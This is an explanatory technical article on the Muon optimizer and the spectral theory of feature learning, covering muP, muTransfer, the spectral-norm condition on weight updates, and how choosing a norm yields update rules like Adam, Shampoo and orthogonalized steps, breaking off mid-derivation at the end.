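# Muon and the Spectral Theory of Feature Learning: From Infinite-Width Theory to Large-Scale Training

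## What problem did the theory of wide networks set out to solve?

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for changing a neural network's weights during training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used it in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters. While most optimizers treat a network's weights as one long list of numbers, Muon works on whole matrices of weights and reshapes each update to act about equally strongly in every direction. The mathematics behind this idea began with theoretical networks of infinite width. It was first used to explain how a network's internal activations change during training, and later to save computation.

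### Weights, gradients and learning rates

A neural network passes a vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix W and then usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The resulting entries are the layer's activations, or features, and their number is the layer's width. A matrix that turns n inputs into m outputs has fan-in n and fan-out m. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

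The gradient G of the loss has one entry for every weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes G on a small random batch of data and takes the step W ← W − ηG, where η is the learning rate. Training is slow if η is too small, and the loss rises sharply and the run diverges if η is too large. Momentum replaces the single gradient with a running total, M ← βM + G, which smooths out the noise of individual batches. The optimizer Adam also divides each entry of the momentum by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so that every weight moves by roughly η per step regardless of its gradient's size. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The learning rate, β and the size of the random initial weights are hyperparameters,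 settings that people must choose before training starts.

### The size of a matrix

Much of what follows depends on how we measure the size of an update. For example, the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. A stretches no vector by more than a factor of three, and it shrinks none. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of A, and the larger is its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √10, or about 3.16. Summing the squared singular values instead gives the same result, √(9 + 1). The root-mean-square size of the entries is √(10/4), or about 1.58. For a weight update, this quantity is called the update RMS.

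These measures differ little for a 2×2 matrix but greatly for a wide layer. An n×n matrix whose entries are all +1 stretches the vector (1, …, 1) by a factor of n. If the entries are instead ±1 with random signs, the spectral norm is only about 2√n, a standard result in random matrix theory that *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) relies on. At n = 4,096, the two spectral norms are 4,096 and about 128, although the matrices have the same Frobenius norm and the same RMS.

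### Why the best learning rate moves

The same contrast explains why a fixed learning rate has a larger effect in a wider network. Microsoft's *µTransfer* (2022), a blog post on the research described below, explains that random initial weights are uncorrelated, while gradient updates are correlated because they come from data. A unit with n inputs adds up n terms. When the weights are random, the terms partly cancel and their sum grows like √n, so initial weights of size 1/√n keep it at order one. The terms that an update contributes tend to have the same sign, so their sum grows like n. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate η at any width. So when a hidden layer widens from 256 to 4,096 units, one step at the same learning rate has about sixteen times the effect on each unit.

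In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers by SGD at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest, if training did not diverge outright. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, showed a similar shift under Adam.

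One can repeat the hyperparameter search on a small network, but this is impractical on a large one. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) notes that a search over k hyperparameters with m values each takes m^k training runs. Three hyperparameters with five values each would therefore require 125 complete runs of a model that a company may be able to afford to train only once. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that for training runs of that size "it is not feasible to do extensive model-specific tuning".

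### The infinite-width limit and the frozen features

Theorists had turned to wide networks for another reason. They wanted to work out what training does, but the training of an ordinary network is too complicated to solve exactly. In a wide layer, however, each unit adds up many terms, and a sum of many random terms can be predictable even when the individual terms are not. As the width goes to infinity, the randomness averages out, and theorists can write down what training does.

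The best-known early result concerns the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how far a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the width of a suitably scaled network grows, this kernel converges to a fixed function and stays fixed throughout training. (*A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) restates both theorems.) A network with a fixed kernel amounts to a linear model, because training only reweights the features given by the random initial weights, and the weights hardly move. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls this lazy training and shows that almost any model will exhibit it, given a suitable scale factor and an initial output close to zero.

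*Tensor Programs V* shows the freezing in a toy network with one input x, one output, n hidden units and no nonlinearity, so that f(x) = VᵀUx. The hidden activations are the entries of Ux. Under the standard scaling, the entries of U start at size 1 and those of V at size 1/√n. One step of SGD changes V by ηθU and U by ηθV, where θ is a number of order one that depends on the example. The new output therefore contains the term ηθUᵀUx, and UᵀU is about n because it is a sum of n squares. With η = 1, the output grows in proportion to the width.

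With η = 1/n, the output changes by a sensible amount, but the entries of U, which have size 1, move by only about n^(−3/2), or four millionths at a width of 4,096. The hidden activations therefore barely change. To make both the activations and the output change, the two layers must be treated differently. If V starts at size 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the learning rate is 1/n for V and n for U, then the entries of U and the output both change by an amount of order one at any width.

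In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) called the frozen features a "fatal weakness" of the tangent-kernel theory as a model of real networks, since pretraining is useful precisely because it builds features that other tasks can use. They illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as vectors. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while in a limit that allows features to change, cities and states separated into groups.

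In this literature, feature learning means that the typical entry of a layer's activations is of order one, and that training changes it by an amount of order one, however wide the layer. The features need not be interpretable to a person. Yang, Simon and Bernstein suggest the alternative name "nontrivial feature evolution", and argue that any other reasonable notion of feature learning requires at least this much.

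### Which scalings allow features to move

Yang and Hu then classified the limits of a natural family of scaling rules. They described each rule by how three things depend on the width n: a fixed multiplier n^(−a) in front of each weight matrix, the initial size n^(−b) of its trainable entries, and a learning rate ηn^(−c). The exponents a and b may differ from layer to layer. They excluded rules whose learning rate is so large that activations or outputs grow without bound as width increases, or so small that the network's function does not change in any fixed number of steps. Every remaining rule has a well-defined infinite-width limit in which either the features evolve or the network follows a fixed kernel, but never both, a result they called the Dynamical Dichotomy theorem. The standard scaling has a kernel limit once its learning rate is lowered enough to prevent the unbounded growth.

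Yang and Hu proved the theorem for multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of layers) trained with SGD, over a training time that does not grow with width. It describes only the infinite-width limit. As they point out, standard networks of ordinary width do learn features, so the theorem cannot show that existing practice was failing. But it implies that standard practice should get worse, relative to the best possible practice, as networks widen.

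Among the rules that let features move, Yang and Hu singled out one that lets every weight matrix change as much as possible without causing a blow-up. They named it the maximal update parametrization, or muP. *Tensor Programs V* gives it in the following form, with the standard setting in parentheses where it differs.

| | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
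| Initial variance | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in² (1/fan-in) |
| SGD learning rate | η · fan-out (η) | η | η/fan-in (η) |
| Adam learning rate | η | η/fan-in (η) | η/fan-in (η) |

The entry for hidden weights under Adam corrects the sixteenfold effect described above. A Transformer also needs a different scale for its attention scores, which set how much one token draws on another.

### From a limit to a tuning method

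The theory suggested a practical way to tune large networks, though no one had proved that it would work. Suppose a setting c multiplies a sum of n random terms. The sum grows like √n, so the best c shrinks like 1/√n, and a value tuned at one n is wrong at another. Now write c = α/√n. The best α settles to a constant as n grows, so we can find it on a small problem and copy it to a large one. If muP networks approach a common limit as width grows, the learning rate η in the table should behave like α. Yang, Hu and colleagues built a three-step procedure called µTransfer on this hypothesis: set up the large model in muP, tune a smaller version of it, and copy the settings across. Reusing settings in this way is called hyperparameter transfer.

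Their largest test used a 6.7-billion-parameter model based on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They cut the width from 4,096 to 256 to get a proxy model with about 40 million parameters. They trained this proxy 467 times with randomly drawn settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens of text and 117 times on 16 billion, and then trained the large model on 300 billion tokens with the settings they had chosen. The whole search used about 7% as much compute as the final run. They also tuned BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter language model, through a 13-million-parameter proxy. That search used as much compute as training BERT-large once, and it lowered the loss to 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. Settings copied from the proxy without muP made training diverge. These compute figures are for the search for settings, whereas the savings that advocates of Muon claim are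 in the training run itself.

The compute figure is simple arithmetic and holds up, but the GPT-3-type model's gain in quality is harder to measure, because the comparison mixes the effect of muP with at least two other differences. The model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a fresh run with the original GPT-3 settings. But the fresh run used a different form of attention by mistake. It also ran in 16-bit arithmetic, while the GPT-3-type model ran in 32-bit because 16-bit attempts had diverged, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the comparison run. On most tasks the model performed about as well as the published model with 13 billion parameters, which is twice its size, though the abstract of a Microsoft Research talk at the Broad Institute qualifies this match "with some asterisks".

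The theory also has a gap, which its inventors acknowledged. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a width where the network itself is still far from its limit. Otherwise there would be no point in training the large network. Experiments showed that such widths exist, but *Tensor Programs V* does not explain why. A proof came only much later, for the much simpler case of linear networks. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou (2026) with the first formal proof.

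Not every setting transfers. The 2022 paper excluded weight decay and other settings used mainly to prevent overfitting, and that exclusion has become more important since. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research finds that µTransfer helps mainly early in training, and that weight decay must be adjusted to extend the benefit. The title of another paper, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (2025), makes a stronger claim. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) finds that the best settings for short runs also do not transfer to long ones without adjustment.

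### Who took it up

Companies that build large models were involved from the start. Yang and Hu both worked at Microsoft in 2020. The hyperparameter-transfer paper, in its NeurIPS proceedings version, lists five authors at Microsoft and five at OpenAI (Igor Babuschkin, Szymon Sidor, David Farhi, Nick Ryder and Jakub Pachocki). Microsoft's reason for the partnership was that the larger a model was, the less well tuned it was likely to be, so the largest models stood to gain the most.

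The public record is less clear about what OpenAI did with muP afterwards. The GPT-4 report describes "optimization methods" with very predictable behaviour across scales, which let the company forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) lists Babuschkin and Farhi among the report's authors. This overlap in personnel makes it plausible that OpenAI used muP, which would fit the description, but other techniques would fit too, and the report does not disclose the training method.

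*Straight to Zero* (2025) describes muP as "seeing growing application" in language models and cites work by Dey and colleagues (2023), Shen and colleagues (2024) and Hu and colleagues (2024). Researchers at the chip company Cerebras and at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, were still extending muP in 2026. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived its rules for grouped-query attention, a variant of the attention layer.

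They also remark that muP can be hard to derive for a new architecture. Yang had heard a similar complaint by 2023, when he was at Elon Musk's xAI. The original derivation tracks the distribution of every activation throughout training, and Yang, Simon and Bernstein conceded that, anecdotally, few people in the field understood the principles behind it. So they rederived the same rules using elementary linear algebra, from a single requirement on the spectral norms of the weights and their updates.

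## How does the spectral norm of an update decide whether features are learned?

In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang and colleagues restate feature learning in terms of vector lengths. If each of a layer's n activations is of order one, their squares add up to about n, so the activation vector h has length about √n. Both ‖h‖ and ‖Δh‖, where Δh is the change in h after a training step, should be Θ(√n), meaning they stay between two fixed positive multiples of √n however large n becomes.

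A weight matrix W must therefore turn a vector of length √fan-in into one of length √fan-out. For example, a matrix from 1,000 units to 4,000 must turn a length of about 32 into a length of about 63, a stretch by a factor of 2. The spectral condition sets the spectral norm, or maximum stretch, to this same factor, for the weights and also for each update ΔW:

‖W‖ = Θ(√(fan-out/fan-in)) and ‖ΔW‖ = Θ(√(fan-out/fan-in)).

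Double bars around a matrix here mean its spectral norm. Between two hidden layers of equal width, both norms must stay of order one. The first layer of a language model is an exception because its input is all zeros except for a single 1 that marks the current token. That vector has length 1 instead of √fan-in, so 1 replaces the fan-in in the formula.

### One example and one training step

The derivation starts with a deep linear network, in which each layer multiplies by its weight matrix and applies no nonlinear function. The network takes one SGD step on one example. Suppose that the activations h entering a layer, and their change Δh, already have lengths of order √fan-in. After the step, the layer's output is (W + ΔW)(h + Δh), so it has changed by

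ΔW h + W Δh + ΔW Δh.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix increases its length by a factor of at most the matrix's spectral norm (submultiplicativity). Each of the three terms is therefore at most of order √(fan-out/fan-in) · √fan-in = √fan-out, and so is their sum. This prevents the typical size of the activations from growing with width.

A large spectral norm alone does not guarantee that activations change, because the matrix ΔW can still send many vectors to zero. The lower bound on the change holds only if ΔW strongly stretches the layer's input h, and gradient descent guarantees that it does. For a single input, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to W as g hᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. With learning rate η, the update is ΔW = −η g hᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so it stretches only the part of a vector that lies along h, and its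 single nonzero singular value is η‖g‖‖h‖. Applying ΔW to h gives −η g ‖h‖², whose length is exactly the spectral norm of ΔW times ‖h‖.

If h = (3, 4), g = (1, 0) and η = 0.1, the update has rows (−0.3, −0.4) and (0, 0) and a spectral norm of 0.5. It maps h, which has length 5, to (−2.5, 0), which has length 2.5. It maps (4, −3), which also has length 5, to zero.

So the term ΔW h has a length of order √fan-out, and the whole change does too unless the other two terms cancel it. A similar argument for the random initial weights gives the size of the activations themselves. A matrix of random Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ stretches a fixed vector by about σ√fan-out, and its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, is about σ(√fan-in + √fan-out). It therefore stretches the fixed vector by at least half the maximum whenever the fan-out is no smaller than the fan-in, which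 Yang and colleagues assume for every layer except the last. If the activations at one layer have the correct length, those at the next layer do too, so the argument applies to each layer in turn, starting from the input.

### Why the size of the entries misleads

The update and the initial weights differ greatly in stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix divided by its squared spectral norm. The stable rank is roughly the number of singular values comparable to the largest. It is 1 for a rank-one matrix and 10/9 for a matrix with singular values 3 and 1. For a random n×n matrix, it grows in proportion to n.

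Two matrices with the same spectral norm can have entries of very different sizes. If an n×n matrix of random initial weights has spectral norm 1, its entries are of order 1/√n. A rank-one update with the same spectral norm has entries of order 1/n. At a width of 4,096, these are about 0.016 and 0.00024. The update's entries are 64 times smaller, yet it changes the activations by a comparable amount. This is why the individual weights of a very wide network can hardly move during training, as theorists often remark, even though the matrix as a whole changes enough for the network to learn features.

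Several earlier optimizers made the Frobenius norm of each update proportional to the Frobenius norm of the weights. Because the weights have a high stable rank and the updates a low one, this rule makes the update's spectral norm too large by a factor of about √n. A 2020 paper that Bernstein co-wrote had supported the rule by assuming that weights and updates have the same structure, an assumption the 2023 paper calls flawed. Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026) make a similar mistake in *Extending μP*, where they conclude that LAMB, which uses the Frobenius rule, needs no correction for width. Their derivation treats the Frobenius and spectral norms of the weight matrix as about equal, which is false for random initial weights. However, they report that LAMB's learning rate transferred across widths in their tests.

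### More steps, nonlinearities and batches

Real training differs from the linear example in three ways, and extending the argument to each requires an assumption. The argument extends to further steps if the updates don't cancel the existing weights or activations, because their sizes then have the same order after a step as before it. Exact cancellation between large matrices is unlikely without some special cause, and adding a little randomness to the learning rate would prevent it.

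When a nonlinear function follows each layer, its input and output activations must have lengths of the same order. Common functions satisfy this. For example, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplies the length by about 1/√2 when its inputs are roughly symmetric around zero.

The update for a batch of B examples is the average of B rank-one matrices, so it can have rank as high as B and cannot align perfectly with every input. Yang and colleagues assume that the other examples do not cancel an example's own contribution, and that B stays fixed as width grows. Under these assumptions, averaging weakens the contribution only by a constant factor, so the scaling with width does not change.

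They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Using batches of various sizes, they computed one update to the middle weight matrix of three-layer networks with hidden layers of width 300. The update's stable rank stayed below 10 even for large batches, though it could have been as high as 300. The average alignment, which is the length of ΔW h as a fraction of its maximum, did not fall much as the batches grew. The results looked similar after training. This is probably because the activations entering the layer and the gradients returning to it both had low stable rank across a batch, so the examples shared a few dominant directions.

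The low rank persisted even at batch sizes the theory does not cover, but this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues list the fixed batch size as a limitation of muP, because the largest batch that still speeds up training efficiently usually grows with model size.

### muP from linear algebra

The spectral condition does not mention initial variances or learning rates, but both follow from it. The initial weights have spectral norm about σ(√fan-in + √fan-out). Setting this equal to √(fan-out/fan-in) gives

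σ = Θ((1/√fan-in) · min{1, √(fan-out/fan-in)}).

The variance σ² is of order 1/fan-in for a hidden layer of constant width and 1/fan-in² for an output layer with a single unit, as in the muP table above.

The learning rate requires the size of the gradient G. A well-scaled step changes the loss by an amount of order one. To first order, this change is the sum, over all weights, of each entry of ΔW times the corresponding entry of G. Under SGD, ΔW is a multiple of G, and both have low stable rank, so the sum is about ‖ΔW‖ · ‖G‖ in size. The condition fixes ‖ΔW‖, which leaves ‖G‖ of order √(fan-in/fan-out). The step η‖G‖ therefore has the required norm if

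η = Θ(fan-out/fan-in).

This formula reproduces all three SGD entries in the muP table. The network's input dimension does not change with width, so the rate for input weights grows with fan-out. Hidden layers have equal fan-in and fan-out, so their rate stays constant. The output dimension is also fixed, so the rate for output weights falls as 1/fan-in. The formula also covers networks whose hidden layers have different widths, which the original table did not.

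A training program could avoid this calculation by dividing each gradient by its spectral norm, but measuring that norm at every step takes a lot of compute. The Frobenius norm takes less and can be used instead, because the two norms are of the same order for a matrix of low stable rank.

Adam needs a different rule because the size of its steps does not depend on the size of the gradient. Without its running averages, Adam moves each weight by η against the sign of its gradient. For a single training example, the sign of g_i h_j is the sign of g_i times the sign of h_j, so the update still has rank one. Its spectral norm therefore equals its Frobenius norm, which for an n×n matrix with entries of size η is √(n²η²) = ηn. With η = 0.001, the norm is 1 at a width of 1,000 and 4 at a width of 4,000, where η must fall to 0.00025 to bring the norm back to 1. For a rectangular matrix, the norm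 is η√(fan-in · fan-out), and the condition gives η = Θ(1/fan-in), as Gupta and colleagues also derive.

Other derivations reach the same result. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) derives it by counting the correlated terms that each output unit adds up, as in the sixteenfold example above. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024), a tutorial that builds on the 2023 derivation, tracks only the sizes of activations and gradients, without matrix norms, so it can treat frozen features in the same framework.

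The elementary argument does not cover Adam with batches, so Yang and colleagues use Tensor Programs, the method behind the original muP derivation, to show that the update's Frobenius and spectral norms remain of the same order. They use the same method to prove that muP satisfies the spectral condition throughout training, at sufficiently large width and for almost every learning rate. muP is the only stable scaling rule of its kind that satisfies this condition.

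### Where the other scalings go wrong

Standard scaling gives every layer an initial size of σ = 1/√fan-in and the same learning rate. Hidden layers of equal width start with the right spectral norm. An output layer with one unit starts with a spectral norm of order 1, but the condition requires 1/√n, where n is the width. This is harmless at first because the random output weights are not aligned with the activations, so most of the sum cancels. As training aligns them, the output can grow by a factor of √n, which is 64 at a width of 4,096.

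The neural tangent kernel scaling uses the same initial weights with a learning rate of 1/fan-in. Its oversized output weights enlarge the gradient reaching the hidden layers by a factor of √n, but the learning rate for those layers is n times smaller than muP's. A hidden update therefore has only 1/√n of the required spectral norm, so the change in the features shrinks toward zero as the network widens.

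Yang and colleagues demonstrated the difference on 200 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. They trained three-layer networks at widths from 16 to 4,096, using muP for one set and the tangent-kernel scaling for the other. After 10,000 steps, the average training loss was below 0.01 at every width. They then compared each network with its state before training:

| Quantity, as width n grows | muP | Tangent-kernel scaling |
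|---|---|---|
| Relative change in hidden features | roughly constant | falls as 1/√n |
| Relative change in hidden weights, spectral norm | roughly constant | falls as 1/√n |
| Alignment of output weights with activations after training | order one | order 1/√n |

Under muP, the relative change in the hidden weights, measured by the Frobenius norm, also fell with width, although the relative change in the features was the same at every width. The theory strictly applies only when the number of steps is small compared with the width, but here the steps outnumbered the units in every network. The close agreement between the theory and the results surprised the researchers. Both sets of networks fitted the training images. The experiment measured changes inside the networks but did not compare their accuracy on new images.

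Standard scaling has less severe consequences in practice than the theory suggests. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* that no single learning rate suits every layer under SGD, because the hidden layers need one that falls like 1/√n and the output layer needs one that falls like 1/n. Yet networks trained with a single rate do learn features, and their best rate often falls only about as fast as 1/√n.

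*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt et al., 2025) traces this to the loss function. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which converts the outputs into probabilities between 0 and 1, so its gradient with respect to the outputs stays bounded however large they become. The paper proves for multilayer perceptrons trained by SGD that, at learning rates between order 1/n and order 1/√n, the outputs diverge with width while the hidden activations and gradients remain stable. At 1/√n, the hidden layers keep learning features. Under a squared-error loss, growing outputs destabilize the whole network. A network can thus violate the spectral condition at its output layer and still train well.

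### When updates are no longer close to rank one

The learning-rate rule for Adam depends on updates being aligned and low-rank, and researchers disagree about how long they stay that way in language-model training. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single unit with C inputs and a batch of B independent examples. Part of the change in the unit's output on one example comes from that example's own gradient, which aligns perfectly with its input. The rest comes from the other B − 1 examples. Each of these contributes less by a factor of about √C, because independent inputs are nearly perpendicular, but together they contribute about √B times as much as one of them. Their combined contribution therefore outweighs the example's own when B is much larger than C.

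In a language model, each token counts as an example. Kosson and colleagues used batches of 1,048,576 tokens and layers with at most 6,144 inputs, so in this simple model the interference would be about 13 times larger than the example's own contribution. Real gradients are correlated, especially early in training, and this correlation initially preserves the alignment that muP assumes. Kosson and colleagues compared how strongly the updates and the weights align with a layer's inputs. According to muP, the ratio of these alignments should grow like √C. In their runs, it soon fell to about one at every width.

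After that point, weight decay kept the relative change in features similar across widths. Decay shrinks the weights while updates enlarge them. Once the two balance, the relative size of an update depends only on the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. Networks of different widths therefore behave alike if the coefficient increases by the same factor as the learning rate decreases. Gupta and colleagues derive the same rule from the spectral condition by requiring the decay term and the gradient term to have norms of the same order.

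Haas and colleagues measured alignment with the spectral norm, where Kosson and colleagues had used the Frobenius norm, and reached a different conclusion. In Transformers trained with AdamW, alignment declined somewhat over about 2,000 batches but hardly depended on width. They suggest that an increase in the rank of the accumulated updates looks like a loss of alignment when the measure is based on the size of entries.

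Both findings can be right. If the stable rank of the updates rises, their Frobenius norm grows relative to their spectral norm, so alignment measured by the Frobenius norm falls even if the spectral measure stays constant. The spectral condition would still hold, but the rule that converts it into a learning rate for Adam would not. In the extreme case, an n×n update with entries of size η and random signs has a spectral norm of about 2η√n instead of ηn. Going from width 1,000 to 4,000 would then require only halving η. Everett and colleagues likewise derive a rate of order 1/√n for hidden layers under Adam without alignment. They trained tens of thousands of models and found that the assumptions behind muP would often have excluded the best learning-rate scaling.

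### What the condition leaves open

The spectral condition is sufficient but not necessary for feature learning, since a network that trains only its first layer also changes the activations in every later layer. The condition gives the maximal scaling, because training blows up if the spectral norm of any layer's weights or updates grows faster with width than the condition allows.

The spectral condition does not determine constants, since Θ omits any factor that does not depend on width. Doubling the learning rate at every width leaves the condition satisfied, even if the doubled rate makes training diverge. Everett and colleagues found that tuning a separate constant for each type of layer was essential to good performance. They tuned these constants on small models and reused them in models with up to 26.8 billion parameters.

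The condition also assumes a fixed number of layers. Transformers use residual blocks, each of which adds its output to a running vector of activations. If each of L blocks changed that vector by an amount of order one in the same direction, the total change would grow in proportion to L. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to networks of growing depth. It measures vectors by the root-mean-square size of their entries, so that a well-scaled matrix has norm of order one whatever its shape.

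A two-matrix block applies matrices with norms w₁ and w₂ and multiplies the result by a factor α. The updates to these matrices have norms d₁ and d₂, and they add three terms to the output, one from each update alone and one from both together. Zheng and colleagues require each term to contribute an amount of order 1/L, so α d₂w₁, α w₂d₁ and α d₁d₂ must all be of that order. Therefore w₁ and d₁ have the same order, as do w₂ and d₂, and α w₁w₂ is also of order 1/L. If the weights have norms of order one, α must shrink like 1/L. A block with only one matrix has no term that multiplies two updates, so α may be as large as order 1/√L.

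The condition also does not determine what the features represent or whether a person could interpret them. Yang and colleagues' claim that any other definition of feature learning must at least satisfy theirs is open to dispute. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition of features for the tangent-kernel limit, where each unit's activation stays at its initial value. Under this definition, features still capture correlations between data points and change during training.

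The condition limits the size of an update but does not determine its direction. In a square layer, a rank-one update whose only nonzero singular value is 1 satisfies it, and so does an update whose singular values all equal 1, which acts equally strongly in every direction. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as taking the step of a given spectral norm that lowers the loss fastest.

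## How does a choice of norm produce an update rule?

For a small change ΔW in a weight matrix, the loss changes by about ⟨G, ΔW⟩, which is the sum of each entry of the gradient G times the matching entry of ΔW. This linear estimate cannot select a step on its own, because doubling any downhill step doubles the predicted gain. In reality the gradient changes along the way, so the estimate gets worse as the step grows. Steepest descent adds a penalty for size and takes the ΔW that minimizes

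⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (λ/2)‖ΔW‖².

Here ‖ΔW‖ can be any norm, not only the spectral norm. The sharpness λ measures how quickly the linear estimate loses accuracy as the step grows.

To solve the problem, we can write ΔW = −cT, where T has norm one and c is the step size. The expression becomes −c⟨G, T⟩ + λc²/2. For any c, the best T maximizes ⟨G, T⟩, and the maximum is the dual norm of G, written ‖G‖†. That leaves −c‖G‖† + λc²/2, which is smallest at c = ‖G‖†/λ. The sharpness λ therefore affects only the step size, while the norm affects both the size and the direction. The map from G to the best T is called a duality map. Under the Frobenius norm, the best T is G divided by its Frobenius norm, so the step is −G/λ, which is ordinary gradient descent with learning rate 1/λ.

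### The step under the spectral norm

We can write any matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. G stretches each unit vector vᵢ, a column of V, by the singular value σᵢ and turns it to point along uᵢ, the matching column of U. The first-order gain is then

⟨G, T⟩ = σ₁(u₁ᵀTv₁) + σ₂(u₂ᵀTv₂) + …

If T has spectral norm one, Tvᵢ has length at most one, so no bracketed term can exceed one and the gain cannot exceed the sum of the singular values. The matrix UVᵀ reaches this limit because it sends every vᵢ to uᵢ. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm of G, which is the dual of the spectral norm. The full step is therefore −(nuclear norm/λ)·UVᵀ, which *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) also derives. If some singular values are zero, other matrices achieve the same gain, because what they do in those directions doesn't affect it.

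The singular values of the step are equal because the spectral norm limits each direction separately. Stretching v₁ by the full amount doesn't reduce how far the step can stretch v₂, so the best step stretches every direction by the full amount, even where the gradient is weak. Under the Frobenius norm, the directions share one limit, and the best step divides it in proportion to the gradient's singular values. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) recounts that Carlson and colleagues used the spectral version in 2015 to train restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network.

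Suppose the gradient is the earlier example matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and singular values 3 and 1. It scales (1, 1) and (1, −1) without turning them, so U equals V and UVᵀ is the identity matrix. We can compare three updates of spectral norm one by their gain, meaning their inner product with the gradient. The identity gains 2 + 2 = 4, which equals the nuclear norm, 3 + 1. The gradient divided by 3 gains (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 3.33. The signs of the gradient form a matrix of ones with spectral norm 2, so we halve it, and the gain is (2 + 1 + 1 + 2)/2 = 3.

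The ranking changes if a different norm limits the step:

| Quantity limited to one | Gain of identity | Gain of rescaled gradient | Gain of signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 4 | 3.33 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | 2.83 | 3.16 | 3 |
| Largest entry | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Each step is optimal under the norm used to derive it, so the derivation of UVᵀ cannot show that orthogonalization trains networks faster. Whether it does depends on which norm best describes the curvature of the loss.

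### Adam and Shampoo without their averages

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) showed in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* that two existing optimizers contain such steps, although their inventors derived them from other theories. Adam's step is −ηm/√v, where m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square. Without the averaging, it reduces to sign descent, the sign-based step described earlier. Sign descent moves in the steepest-descent direction when the norm is the largest absolute entry.

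Sign descent limits each matrix separately, even though that norm seems to ignore how the network is divided into matrices. This is because the largest entry in the whole network is also the largest of the layers' largest entries. Bernstein and Newhouse suggest that this per-matrix limit may be a major reason why Adam outperforms plain gradient descent on language models.

Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, keeps two extra matrices for each layer. L accumulates GGᵀ over training and R accumulates GᵀG, and the weights change by

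−η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

Without accumulation, L is GGᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, and its inverse fourth root is UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. Similarly, the inverse fourth root of R is VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ. Each nonzero singular value σ of the gradient therefore becomes σ^(−1/2) · σ · σ^(−1/2) = 1, so the product is UVᵀ. In the example, 3 becomes 3/(√3 · √3) = 1. This result interested optimizer designers because a variant of Shampoo had won one track of AlgoPerf, a 2024 competition for training algorithms.

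The equivalence omits the averages, which matter in practice. If a weight's gradient alternates between +1 and −1 from batch to batch, sign descent moves the weight by the full η every time. In Adam, m settles near zero while √v stays at 1, so the weight hardly moves. Adam takes smaller steps where the gradient is mostly noise, which sign descent cannot do. Shampoo's matrices combine many past gradients, so its updates in practice are generally not orthogonal. Bernstein and Newhouse say that the averages smooth out noise, but that their precise role is "perhaps still an open problem". *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) describes the full Shampoo optimizer as spectral descent adapted to noisy gradients and to the path the weights have taken.

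The equivalence also concerns only the direction of the step. True steepest descent multiplies UVᵀ by the nuclear norm of the gradient, so its steps shrink as the gradient does. Shampoo without accumulation instead multiplies UVᵀ by a learning rate that the user sets. Bernstein and Newhouse treat the norm and the step size as separate choices. Without its averages, their third example, Prodigy, takes the same sign steps as Adam but chooses their size automatically. It starts with a tiny step and enlarges it until the weights leave the region where the initial linear estimate holds.

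### Choosing a norm for each layer

A good norm should make the penalty match the error in the linear estimate. We can calculate this error exactly for a model that predicts Wx from an input x of length √fan-in, with half the mean squared error per output as its loss. Changing W by ΔW changes the loss by ⟨G, ΔW⟩ plus half the average of |ΔWx|²/fan-out, where |ΔWx| is the length of that vector. This length is at most the spectral norm of ΔW times √fan-in, so the extra term is at most

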